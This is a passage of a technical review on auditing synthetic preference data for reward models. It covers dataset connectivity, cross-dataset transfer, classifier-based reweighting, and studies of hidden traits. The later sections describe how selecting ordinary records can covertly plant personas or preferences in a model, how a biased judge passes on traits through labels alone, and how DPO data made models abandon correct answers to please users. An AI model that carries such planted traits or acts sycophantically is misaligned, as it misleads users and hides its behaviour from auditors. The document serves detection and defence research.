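Suppose a reward model adds points for length and for bullet points, and the two features vary independently. Responses in a pair differ in length as often and as much in testing as in training, but their average squared difference in bullet points is 0.09 in training and 9 in testing. Connectivity is then 0.01, because the training pairs provide little information about how judges value bullet points. Swapping the datasets raises connectivity to 1, so the measure, unlike a classifier's accuracy, depends on which dataset is used for training. It also doesn't use the labels.

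In simulations with 16 artificial items, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but increasing connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large enough. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) similarly finds that accuracy can improve when developers sample responses so that the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter in testing.

Pukdee and colleagues then tried the two measures on real preference data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and trained reward models by fitting only a final linear layer on the embeddings of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One of the four datasets, SHP, contains preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments. They tested every reward model on the same set of UltraFeedback pairs, relabeled by a Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

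| Training dataset | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had larger margins than SHP but much lower connectivity, and their reward models were about four points less accurate. Pukdee and colleagues consider this consistent with the two datasets' focus on safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers general instructions.

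Four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't fit it. Its connectivity was about a quarter of HH-RLHF's, but accuracy on it was no lower. Connectivity is by definition 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but the estimate for UltraFeedback itself was 0.0009, lower than SHP's. The new labels can't explain this because connectivity doesn't depend on labels. A more likely explanation is that the embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so with only 10,000 pairs the search for the smallest ratio finds directions in which the training sample happens to vary little. The estimates may still be useful for comparing datasets, but not as absolute values.

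The margins in the table come from the trained reward models, so a developer can't calculate them before training. A model can also have large margins on pairs it ranks wrongly.

A source classifier would probably have separated HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and SHP from UltraFeedback with close to 100% accuracy, because different people or models wrote the responses. All three would then get almost the same audit score, although the reward models trained on them differed by up to four points. A developer can't use a classifier's accuracy to choose between sources when it is close to 100% for all of them.

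### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Le and colleagues used six datasets in two groups. The helpfulness group contains Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. The harmlessness group contains Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, which rates responses on several criteria for responsible AI. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and tested each model on all three datasets in its group.

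Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters on half of a dataset with its original labels, then used it to relabel the other half for an 8-billion-parameter student. For comparison, they also trained 8-billion-parameter models on the original labels.

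Some students were more accurate than their teachers only on the dataset they were trained on. With Llama models and the simplest training method, the student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but was no more accurate on RAIL. A student trained on UltraFeedback beat its teacher by 1.7 points there and by 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful. With Qwen models and a method that encourages confident predictions, the student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF was 1.2 points more accurate than its teacher on that dataset but 0.4 points less accurate on Anthropic Harmless. Changes of less than a point are hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

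But many gains remained when the student was tested on another dataset. In the 12 transfers between datasets with Llama and the simplest method, the student beat its teacher 11 times, and six of those gains were larger than the gain on the student's own dataset. The choice of training dataset affected accuracy more than the source of the labels. Models trained on another dataset's original labels were on average 5.2 points less accurate than models trained on the test dataset's own labels. Replacing the original labels with the small teacher's lowered accuracy by a further 1.15 points with the simplest method.

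The average hides large differences between directions. The table shows the accuracy of Llama reward models trained on the original labels in the harmlessness group.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The model trained on RAIL scored 7.2 points higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The PKU-SafeRLHF model scored 9.9 points lower on RAIL than RAIL's own model. Dataset size doesn't explain this, since RAIL was the smaller dataset, with 7,862 training records compared with 26,874 for PKU-SafeRLHF. A two-sample test gives one result for the pair, so it can't predict a benefit in one direction and a loss in the other.

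The same asymmetry appears in data on humour. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a model trained on preferences from ScaleAI correctly ranked 72% of Reddit pairs, while one trained on Reddit correctly ranked only 52% of ScaleAI pairs.

The loss also depends on how the developer trains the model. Le and colleagues' method penalizes changes to the student's internal representations to keep the student closer to the pretrained model. With HelpSteer3 and the same type of weak labels, the simplest method reached 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful and theirs reached 61.2%. Both used the same datasets, so a two-sample test would have given the same result.

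These losses matter when a reward model has to choose between responses. Le and colleagues had student reward models pick the best of four answers on UltraFeedback. With the simplest method, the student trained on UltraFeedback was right 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the one trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful.

Le and colleagues can't attribute the losses to a single cause because the datasets differ in several ways. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while chosen responses average 389 and 56. The datasets also differ in their rating scales and in whether people or GPT-4 supplied the labels. Relabelling a shared set of pairs, as described earlier, would isolate the effect of the labelling rule, and having the same judge label different pairs would isolate the effect of the prompts and responses.

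### Human and synthetic data at equal cost

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data by spending the same amount on each, from $100 to $1,000, with an extra human-only budget of $13,000. They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. An AI evaluator, gpt-oss-20b, compared each model's answers with the chosen responses in the test set of either Anthropic Helpful or TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries.

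Synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every shared budget, largely because $1,000 buys about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness records but only 769 human ones. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 human records, HelpSteer3 overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but human data never caught up on summarization.

Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic preference data, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. For Llama on summarization, human data alone gave a win rate of 59% and synthetic data alone gave 72%, but every mixture scored between 52% and 56%. They suggest that mixing may dilute the better source. However, dilution alone should have given a result between 59% and 72%, so the two sources may have interfered with each other. The mixture with the most human data contained 9,900 human records, only 100 fewer than the human-only set,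 plus about 6,700 synthetic ones. Each mixture had only two training runs, and nobody measured how the sources differed, so the results give an audit reason to check for a mismatch but don't prove that one caused the drop.

Results also differed greatly between the human sources. Models trained on HelpSteer3 improved steadily as the budget grew, whereas models trained on SHP ended up worse than the untrained models, even though Banerjee and colleagues had restricted SHP to four question-and-answer forums, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and limited each post to one pair. They suggest that Reddit scores reflect humour, visibility and community norms as well as helpfulness, and that imitating forum comments teaches a model the wrong style for an assistant.

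In Pukdee and colleagues' study, by contrast, SHP gave better results than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The studies used different tests and filters, but the type of model probably matters too. A reward model only has to learn which of two comments is better, and can apply that to responses in another style, whereas a language model that imitates the comments also picks up their style. The difference between Reddit comments and assistant responses could therefore harm the language model without harming the reward model.

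### The AI evaluator and the human reference

The AI evaluator may have favoured models trained on the synthetic data, because the synthetic labels also came from an AI judge. If AI judges share preferences that people lack, models trained on those labels would score higher for satisfying them. To check the evaluator, two of the authors judged 50 helpfulness comparisons. One agreed with the evaluator 72% of the time and the other 76%, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. With only 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The check doesn't show whether the evaluator favoured models trained on synthetic data. To test that, people would have to compare answers from models trained on each source and see whether the gap between the sources differed from the one the evaluator found.

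The synthetic data also resembled the test. Banerjee and colleagues used Anthropic conversations as examples of format and length, and filtered the generated ones to match their lengths. HelpSteer3's responses were much longer. Models trained on the synthetic data gave answers averaging 82 tokens, versus 288 for HelpSteer3. For summaries, the averages were 92 tokens for synthetic data and 213 for human data, and the evaluator's instructions put brevity and clean formatting ahead of coverage. Some of the advantage may therefore come from matching the test rather than from the AI labels.

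These results make it risky to treat human data as the reference in an audit without checking it first. A synthetic dataset that matched SHP perfectly would pass a two-sample test and still be poor training data for an assistant, while one that differed from SHP might be better. A better reference is a smaller set of prompts and responses from the product's intended use, with labels that follow the developer's own standard. Even then, a rejection shows only that the training data differ from the reference, and the developer has to measure the effect on a trained model.

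### Evidence that would validate an audit score

The closest existing validation of a classifier-based score comes from older language tasks. In *Domain Divergences* (2020), Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues trained models in one domain and tested them in another, in 130 combinations covering part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition and sentiment analysis. They checked how well 12 distance measures predicted the drop in accuracy. One measure, the rescaled accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the domains apart, correlated with the drop at 0.48, 0.43 and 0.54 on the three tasks. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits* (2020) used the same design and also found that most of its distance measures correlated with performance.

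A correlation of 0.5 is useful but weak. If the values are normally distributed, then of two combinations, the one with the higher classifier score also has the larger loss about two times in three. Simple measures can do better, and Kashyap and colleagues got a correlation of 0.72 on sentiment using only word frequencies. But they assumed that the same text would get the same label in both domains, and two groups of preference judges may disagree about the same text.

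A similar study for preference data could have four steps:

1. Collect at least a dozen preference datasets and take the same number of records from each.
2. Train a reward model on each dataset and test it on all the others. The loss is the accuracy of the test dataset's own reward model minus the accuracy of the transferred one.
3. Train a source classifier for each pair of datasets, once on whole records and once after removing surface features. Where possible, also compare the judges' labels on shared pairs.
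4. Plot each classifier's accuracy against the loss, choose a tolerance on some of the datasets, and check it on the rest.

Twelve datasets give 132 transfers, but these aren't independent because each dataset appears in 22 of them. The researcher can shuffle the names of the datasets in the list of losses and recalculate the correlation many times to see how strong a correlation would arise by chance.

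Transfer losses differ by direction, so a score that is the same in both directions can at best predict the average loss for each pair of datasets. Le and colleagues' results for Llama models trained on the original labels cover 12 transfers, one in each direction for six pairs. By calculation from their figures, even the best such score would explain only 43% of the variation in the 12 losses. The study should therefore also test measures that depend on direction, such as connectivity.

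The plot should also include artificial mismatches, because real datasets differ in too many ways at once. The researcher could flip labels at random in one copy of a dataset, add a stray line break in another, and reverse the labels on a few safety-related pairs in a third. A good audit score would rise most for the third, provided the researcher measures the loss on safety-related prompts separately. Training new reward models after any attempted correction, such as reweighting the records, would show whether a lower score also means a smaller loss.

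## Reweighting synthetic preferences with a classifier

A developer whose synthetic data fail an audit can reweight the data instead of discarding them. The classifier that found the mismatch also estimates which records are too common and which are too rare, so training can give the common ones less weight and the rare ones more. Reweighting can correct the mix of prompts and responses but not the judges' tastes, and it leaves less usable data.

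### From the classifier's odds to a weight

Suppose an auditor trains a classifier on equal numbers of synthetic and deployment records, without their labels. Let x be a prompt with its two responses, and let P_S(x) and P_D(x) be its probabilities under the synthetic and deployment distributions. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier gives x the following probability of coming from deployment:

$$f(x)=\frac{P_D(x)}{P_D(x)+P_S(x)}$$

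The probability that x is synthetic, 1 − f(x), has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other gives the density ratio used earlier to rank records, which now serves as the weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}=\frac{P_D(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

If the datasets differ in size, the auditor multiplies the odds by the ratio of synthetic to deployment records. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover et al., 2019) used this formula to correct the output of generative models. Weighting generated images of handwritten characters this way raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on them from 66.0% to 68.2%.

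Training multiplies each synthetic record's loss ℓᵢ by its weight:

$$\mathcal L_w(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

A record that is three times as common in the synthetic data as in deployment gets a weight of one third, so the weighted average estimates the loss on deployment data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same weighted loss to reward models. They start from the ratio for whole records, including the labels, and assume that the labelling rule is the same in both distributions, so the label's probability cancels.

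The auditor should score each synthetic record with a classifier that wasn't trained on it. Otherwise the classifier may memorize that the record is synthetic and give it too little weight.

### What the weights cost

In an invented example, both responses in a pair are either formatted, with headings and bullets, or plain.

| Answers | Share of synthetic data | Share of deployment data | Classifier's f | Weight |
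|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted | 90% | 30% | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Plain | 10% | 70% | 0.875 | 7 |

The weights produce the right mix, since 90% × 1/3 is 30% and 10% × 7 is 70%. But with 10,000 synthetic records, the 1,000 plain ones carry 70% of the weight, and any quirks or labelling errors in them count seven times.

The effective sample size measures this loss. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, write it as a share of the n records:

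$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 50,000, so the share is 10,000² / (10,000 × 50,000), or 20%. The 10,000 records therefore carry about as much information as 2,000 records drawn from deployment. This is an approximation, but it lets the developer estimate before any training how much information is lost by reweighting.

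Capping the weights recovers some of the lost effective sample size. If the developer lowers the weight of 7 to 3, the effective sample size rises to 36%, but formatted answers then make up half of the weighted data instead of 30%. The developer can also flatten the weights by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that weights from a good enough classifier are usable after suitable truncation.

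The classifier's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much reweighting reduces the effective sample size. The best possible accuracy in this example is 80%. It would also be 80% if formatted answers made up 60% of the synthetic data and none of the deployment data, but the effective sample size would then be 40%. If plain answers made up 0.1% of the synthetic data and 60.1% of the deployment data, the best possible accuracy would still be 80%, but the effective sample size would be only 0.3%.

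### A worst-case objective with calibrated records

*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents DoRA, a method that combines classifier weights with a second safeguard. DoRA targets the distribution of responses that people prefer and treats the training data as a mixture of that distribution and others, such as the output of language models.

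They first train small BERT classifiers to tell the chosen responses in the original dataset from the other responses. They convert each classifier's probability c into odds, adjust for each source's share of the mixture, and average over the n responses in a record to get the record's calibration value, h. Because c/(1 − c) grows without bound as c approaches 1, they add 1/n to the denominator. With four responses, a probability of 0.999 then gives about 4 instead of 999.

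These classifiers differ from an audit's classifier, which separates two datasets. A high calibration value means a record's responses resemble chosen ones, whether or not the record resembles deployment data.

The second safeguard is distributionally robust optimization. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training data, whereas this method minimizes the loss under the worst distribution within a set distance of the data. In practice, it gives records with high losses exponentially more influence. A few mislabelled records could then dominate training, so Zhu and colleagues multiply each loss by the calibration value first:

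$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\log E\left[\exp\left(\frac{h(z)\,\ell(\theta,z)}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

Here z is a record, E is the average over the training data, and a smaller λ concentrates training more on the records with the largest losses. Suppose λ is 1 and two records have losses of 2 and 1. If both have a calibration value of 1, the record with the larger loss has 2.7 times as much influence on the next update as the other. If the calibration value of the larger-loss record is instead 0.25, it has about 0.15 times as much influence as the other.

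Zhu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF dialogues, summaries of forum posts, and UltraFeedback. In the main experiments, they added two responses from another Mistral model to each original pair and scored the responses with reward models. They then added DoRA to three methods that learn from lists of responses: RRHF, LIRE and a version of DPO. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the datasets' chosen responses on 400 test prompts. The table shows win rates without and with DoRA.

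| Method | Dialogue, Mistral | Dialogue, Llama | Summaries, Mistral | Summaries, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for lists | 75.0 → 78.0 | 81.0 → 82.5 | 53.3 → 55.3 | 54.5 → 59.0 |
| RRHF | 76.5 → 79.8 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 70.0 → 72.0 | 70.8 → 74.0 |
| LIRE | 72.8 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 84.5 | 82.5 → 81.0 | 82.5 → 83.8 |

Win rates rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the median change across all 12 was a gain of about two points. With 400 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of around six points, so only one gain, of 11 points, is convincing on its own. The consistent direction is better evidence that reweighting helps, although the comparisons are not independent because they share models and datasets.

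The gains don't show that weighting works without the worst-case objective. In the ablations, whose DoRA results match the Mistral columns, weighting alone beat the ordinary method in three of six cases and did worse in the other three. For RRHF on summaries, weighting alone cut the win rate from 70.0% to 48.3% and the worst-case objective alone cut it to 52.8%, but the two together raised it to 72.0%. Zhu and colleagues credit a synergy between the two parts, but they report no experiment that explains why combining them raises the win rate when each alone lowers it.

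DoRA also had little effect in some settings. On the original HH-RLHF pairs with Mistral, it raised DPO's win rate from 74.8% to 75.4%, while Robust DPO, which corrects only for flipped labels, reached 77.8%. With Llama, DoRA beat Robust DPO, 75.4% to 74.2%. On UltraFeedback, it raised LIRE's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 28.7% to 31.3%, but that of DPO for lists fell from 18.8% to 18.3%. Zhu and colleagues suspect the classifier had no single target to learn there, because UltraFeedback's chosen responses come from many models.

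### When the sources barely overlap

Weighting fails when the classifier separates the sources almost perfectly, as often happens when different models wrote the responses. It follows from the definitions that once a classifier's true accuracy passes 75%, the effective sample size, as a fraction of the synthetic records, can't exceed twice the classifier's error rate. At 99% accuracy, 10,000 synthetic records have an effective sample size of at most 200.

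The weights are also hard to estimate in this situation. If f changes from 0.99 to 0.999, the classifier's guess stays the same but the weight rises from 99 to 999, so the classifier can be right nearly every time and still give badly wrong odds. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, describe a "density chasm", in which hardly any records from either source fall in the region needed to estimate the ratio.

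Long responses make the problem worse because small differences at each token multiply. Chen and colleagues show that if the ratio at each step varies independently with the same distribution, the average squared weight grows exponentially with sequence length. Under that assumption, if the differences at one token would reduce the effective sample size to 95% of the actual sample size, 100 tokens would reduce it to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

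Knowing the exact weights doesn't solve this. Ackermann and colleagues retrained a reward model as the language model changed, and calculated the weights from the language models' probabilities, without a classifier. They still flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Their full method increased a small model's win rate on summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. But in a separate single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, changing only the penalty that keeps the model near an earlier version reached 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward models brought it to 71.7%. The weights therefore probably account for less than half of the gain.

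Reweighting can't make up for a kind of conversation that is missing from the synthetic data. Suppose 20% of deployment conversations are role-play and the synthetic data contain none. The correct weights then average 0.8 over the synthetic data instead of 1, which is a simple warning sign for the auditor. If a reward model is right on 90% of the other conversations, its accuracy over all deployment data could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. The developer has to collect role-play records to narrow that range.

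### Weights that follow the wrong feature

The classifier assigns weights based on any feature that separates the sources, including superficial ones. Suppose 99% of synthetic records end with a stray line break and no deployment records do. The synthetic records with the line break get a weight of zero and those without it get a weight of 100, so only 100 of 10,000 synthetic records keep any weight. Grover and colleagues warn that artefacts in generated images cause the same problem, because they let a classifier make very confident predictions, which produce extreme weights.

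Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features can never increase the effective sample size. If the means of two normal distributions differ by half a standard deviation in each of d independent variables, the effective sample size is e^(−d/4) of the actual sample size. That is 78% for one variable, 8% for ten and 0.7% for twenty. A text embedding has far more than twenty variables.

Maia Polo and Vicente also tested weighting on ten tabular datasets, adding random noise variables to those with fewer than 32. They created shifts large enough to push the effective sample size below 1% and kept the cases where the shift did the most damage. Even with the true weights, decision trees had higher errors than unweighted trees in 19 of 20 tasks. When the researchers selected variables that helped predict the outcome and estimated weights from those alone, the weighted trees had lower errors than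 unweighted trees in 15 of the 20.

For preference data, this suggests first removing stray characters and matching the generating models, then weighting on a few features that could affect judges' choices, such as topic or whether a response refuses. Formatting may also affect their choices, in which case weights that ignore it could leave the wrong mix of formats.

Weighting towards a target can also reproduce the target's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues give an example with a prompt about how to make pizza dough, where the dataset's preferred answer lists flour, salt and water but leaves out yeast. The model trained with LIRE included yeast. With DoRA, its answer was shorter and closer to the preferred one, and it also left out yeast, although it still included a step for letting the dough rise.

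### Labels that weighting can't correct

Reweighting can't correct the AI's labels. If an AI judge picks the longer response 70% of the time on every topic, and people pick it 60% of the time, the AI's labels will still favor the longer response 70% of the time after reweighting the topics.

Including the label in the classifier's input could help in principle. Weights of 6/7 when the longer response won and 4/3 when it lost would lower the longer response's win rate from 70% to 60%. But the auditor would need human labels to learn those weights, and the AI judge would have to give both answers on similar pairs. If the judge always picks A on a type of pair where people prefer B, there are no synthetic records labeled B to give more weight.

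Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the labels with a smaller human-labelled dataset. The AI judge labels those records too, which shows how much the loss changes when AI labels replace human ones. Training subtracts that difference from the loss on the N AI-labelled records:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{i\in\text{AI}}\ell_i(\text{AI label})-\frac1n\sum_{j\in\text{human}}w_j\big[\ell_j(\text{AI label})-\ell_j(\text{human label})\big]$$

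In the length example, the second term removes the ten-point excess. The weights wⱼ adjust only for differences between the responses in the two datasets. In Xia and colleagues' theory, the number of human labels needed for a given precision is proportional to how often the AI and people disagree.

To test the method, they flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset at random and restored the true labels for a fifth of the records. The task was writing positive film reviews, with GPT-4o-mini in place of human judges. Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels beat the starting model 83.9% of the time. The corrected version won 93.3% of the time, close to the 96.1% with all the true labels. But random flips are easier to correct than a judge's consistent taste for length or formatting. The records with true labels were also a random sample of the same data, so the experiment didn't test whether reweighting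 works when the responses in the two sets differ.

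## Hidden traits in ordinary-looking preference data

Reweighting can correct only the differences that a classifier has found, and some that matter for training are very hard to find. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that training on part of an ordinary preference dataset can change a model's behaviour in ways that cannot be seen in any single record. They selected records and shortened the responses, but added no new text. Depending on which records they kept, the trained models took on particular preferences or a different persona, or replied in a language that never appeared in the data. The same subset affected models with different architectures.

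### How weak signals add up

Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the paper's co-authors, explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Training on a record makes some behaviours slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, including behaviours unrelated to the record's content. Most of these side effects cancel out in a random sample, but they accumulate if someone selects records that favour the same behaviour. The explanation assumes that a model's log-probabilities have an approximately linear structure, which experiments on several language models support.

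In a hypothetical example, each record pushes a model towards a trait by 0.02 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between records. A single record pushes towards the trait 50.8% of the time, so reading it reveals almost nothing. Over 25,000 records, the average push adds up to 500 units, while random variation typically contributes about 158.

Something similar can happen when nobody selects the records. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Most of the increase came from the pairs in which a large model always wrote the chosen response and a tiny model always wrote the rejected one. The large model gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. When the labels on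 these pairs were reversed, the trained model gave way only 0.6% of the time.

The records look harmless. An AI judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with an opinion the user had expressed. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time. An auditor who described the data with readable features, as Movva and colleagues did, could therefore conclude that training on these records would discourage sycophancy.

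Removing suspicious records didn't help either. The researchers dropped up to 60,000 records that a detection method had linked to the change in behaviour, and sycophancy stayed about the same. In earlier work, dropping 30,000 records identified by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. The amount of data mattered more than which records it contained. Training on 10,000 random large-and-tiny pairs raised the sycophancy rate only from 12.5% to 14.3%, and matching the original DPO model took about 75,000 pairs.

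### A judge's bias in the labels alone

In Olmo 3's data, the trait could come from the wording of the responses. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's choices alone could transmit a trait. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five continuations for each list of numbers. A second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. The researchers used the judge's internal probabilities to find the continuations that fitted the biased instruction best and worst, and labelled these as chosen and rejected.

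They then used DPO to train the neutral model on the pairs. For comparison, they trained one copy on the same pairs with every label swapped and another on pairs from an unbiased judge. They gave each model 50 multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal and recorded the probability of each answer. The table shows the shift in preference for the judge's animal relative to the unbiased control, and how often the model trained on normal labels preferred that animal more than the model trained on swapped labels did.

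| Judge's animal | Shift with normal labels | Shift with swapped labels | Normal ahead of swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 82% of questions |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 96% of questions |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 52% of questions |

The labels transmitted the preference for cats and lions, but the result for pandas was no better than chance. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the signal for pandas was weaker because the judge's initial preference for them was weaker.

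They also repeated the process, using the trained models to write new continuations for the judge. In the second round, the difference between normal and swapped labels grew when the models learned by imitating the preferred continuations. With DPO, it shrank for all three animals (from 13.3 to 8.2 for cats). The paper's general claim that the signal strengthens over repeated rounds therefore holds for only one of the two training methods.

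The evidence is also weaker for the kind of judge developers normally use. When the instructed judge had to name the better of two continuations, the model with normal labels came out ahead on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The cat and lion figures are too far below 50% to be chance, so they show a shift in the wrong direction. With judges that had acquired the bias through training, the figures were 58% to 84% for lions and pandas but only 0% to 2% for cats. A biased judge can influence a model through labels on meaningless text, but nobody has yet shown that it does so reliably by giving ordinary verdicts.

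### What a passed test means

The null hypothesis is false in all these cases. Magistrali and colleagues' normal and swapped datasets contain the same pairs with opposite labels, so the total variation distance between them is 1. A classifier that could reproduce the judge's scores would tell the datasets apart every time, but any other classifier has to learn from lists of numbers which continuation an animal-loving model would favour.

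A selected subset also differs greatly from the pool it came from. Suppose someone scores every record in a pool by how strongly it promotes a trait and keeps the top 3%. Every record in the subset is above the cutoff, compared with 3% of the pool, so the distance is 0.97 and the best possible classifier is right 98.5% of the time. But the auditor doesn't know the score, so the classifier has to rely on other features.

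If the classifier has a single feature whose correlation with the score is 0.05, it can distinguish subset records from pool records with about 52.3% accuracy, assuming normally distributed values. By the power formula, the auditor then needs about 3,000 held-out records for the usual 80% power. With a correlation of 0.01, accuracy falls to 50.5% and the test needs about 75,000 records, half of them from the subset, so a subset of 25,000 is too small. A classifier that combined 100 independent features, each with a correlation of 0.01, could reach 54.5% accuracy, but it would need enough training data to learn how to weight them.

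A passed test therefore shows only that this classifier, with these features and this many records, found no difference. The two datasets may still affect a model differently. But selection may leave obvious traces, such as a change in length or topic, that a classifier could easily find.

No published study appears to have run a classifier two-sample test on preference data with a hidden trait. The closest result is on *subliminal learning*, the original form of the effect, in which a model picks up another model's trait by training on unrelated text the other wrote. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a logistic regression to separate number sequences written by a model with an animal preference from those written by a neutral one. Its AUROC was 0.53, and they concluded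 that the two sets were not meaningfully separable.

The result is less reassuring as a two-sample test. With about 500 held-out sequences from each source, an AUROC of 0.53 or more would occur by chance only 5% of the time. The researchers had generated 30,000 sequences per model, so with enough of them held out, 0.53 would be clear evidence of a small difference. A small difference in the data can still have a large effect. In the same study, training on sequences from a model instructed to love Donald Trump raised the rate at which a Qwen model named him from about 0.06% to 78%.

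Simple features can carry much of the signal, at least in small models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in such sequences with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the original model had used each number first. The new sequences still had 40% to 92% of the original effect on models with 160 million parameters. Number counts would therefore be useful features for a classifier on that data, but preference records have no equally obvious features to count.

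Detecting a difference between datasets can be just as uninformative about hidden traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* also tested Tulu 3, whose original DPO data lowered sycophancy from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from the same large and tiny models as in Olmo 3, sycophancy rose to 27.0%. A classifier would almost certainly tell the two datasets apart by the style of their responses, but that difference would give the auditor no reason to suspect sycophancy.

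An auditor who already suspects a trait can test for it in the models that wrote the responses. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of models, the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the chosen and rejected models explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Auditors need another method to find traits they don't already suspect.

### From a dataset to an instruction

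Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, present a detector called SALVE. It looks for the written instruction that would make a model behave most like the data. The search has three steps:

1. **Optimize a soft prompt.** A soft prompt is a list of vectors that takes the place of a model's system prompt but doesn't have to correspond to any words. Training adjusts the vectors, and leaves the model itself unchanged, until the model gives the responses in the dataset as high a probability as possible. For preference records, training minimizes the DPO loss instead.
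2. **Put it into words.** The researchers ask the same model to repeat its system prompt. The model often answers with a readable instruction, but sometimes with a generic one such as "You are a helpful assistant".
3. **Search over sentences.** To make the wording more reliable, SALVE builds it one sentence at a time. The model proposes 16 next sentences for each of four drafts. SALVE uses each extended draft as an ordinary system prompt, measures the loss on 256 training records and keeps the best four. After several rounds it returns the draft with the lowest loss.

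The method has a simple justification when a model wrote the data while following a hidden instruction s*. Let L(s) be the expected loss when the same model follows instruction s instead:

$$L(s)=L(s^*)+E_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a request, p is the model's distribution over responses, and D_KL measures how far apart two distributions are. D_KL is never negative, so no instruction can have a lower expected loss than the original. Hu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other instruction can have an equally low loss. In practice the search finds only an approximation. For selected preference data, they prove a similar result only for a modified loss that accounts for how strongly each record fits the instruction. They don't show that the best instruction is unique in that case.

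The first test of SALVE used number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B models instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The recovered instructions closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between using no instruction and using the original one. LARGO, the earlier method that SALVE extends, identified the animal in seven runs, and seven other methods never did. One of those seven had a language model propose instructions after seeing examples from the dataset, so showing examples to a language model isn't a substitute for optimization. The sentence search wasn't essential here, since sampling many complete instructions and keeping the best also succeeded in 18 runs.

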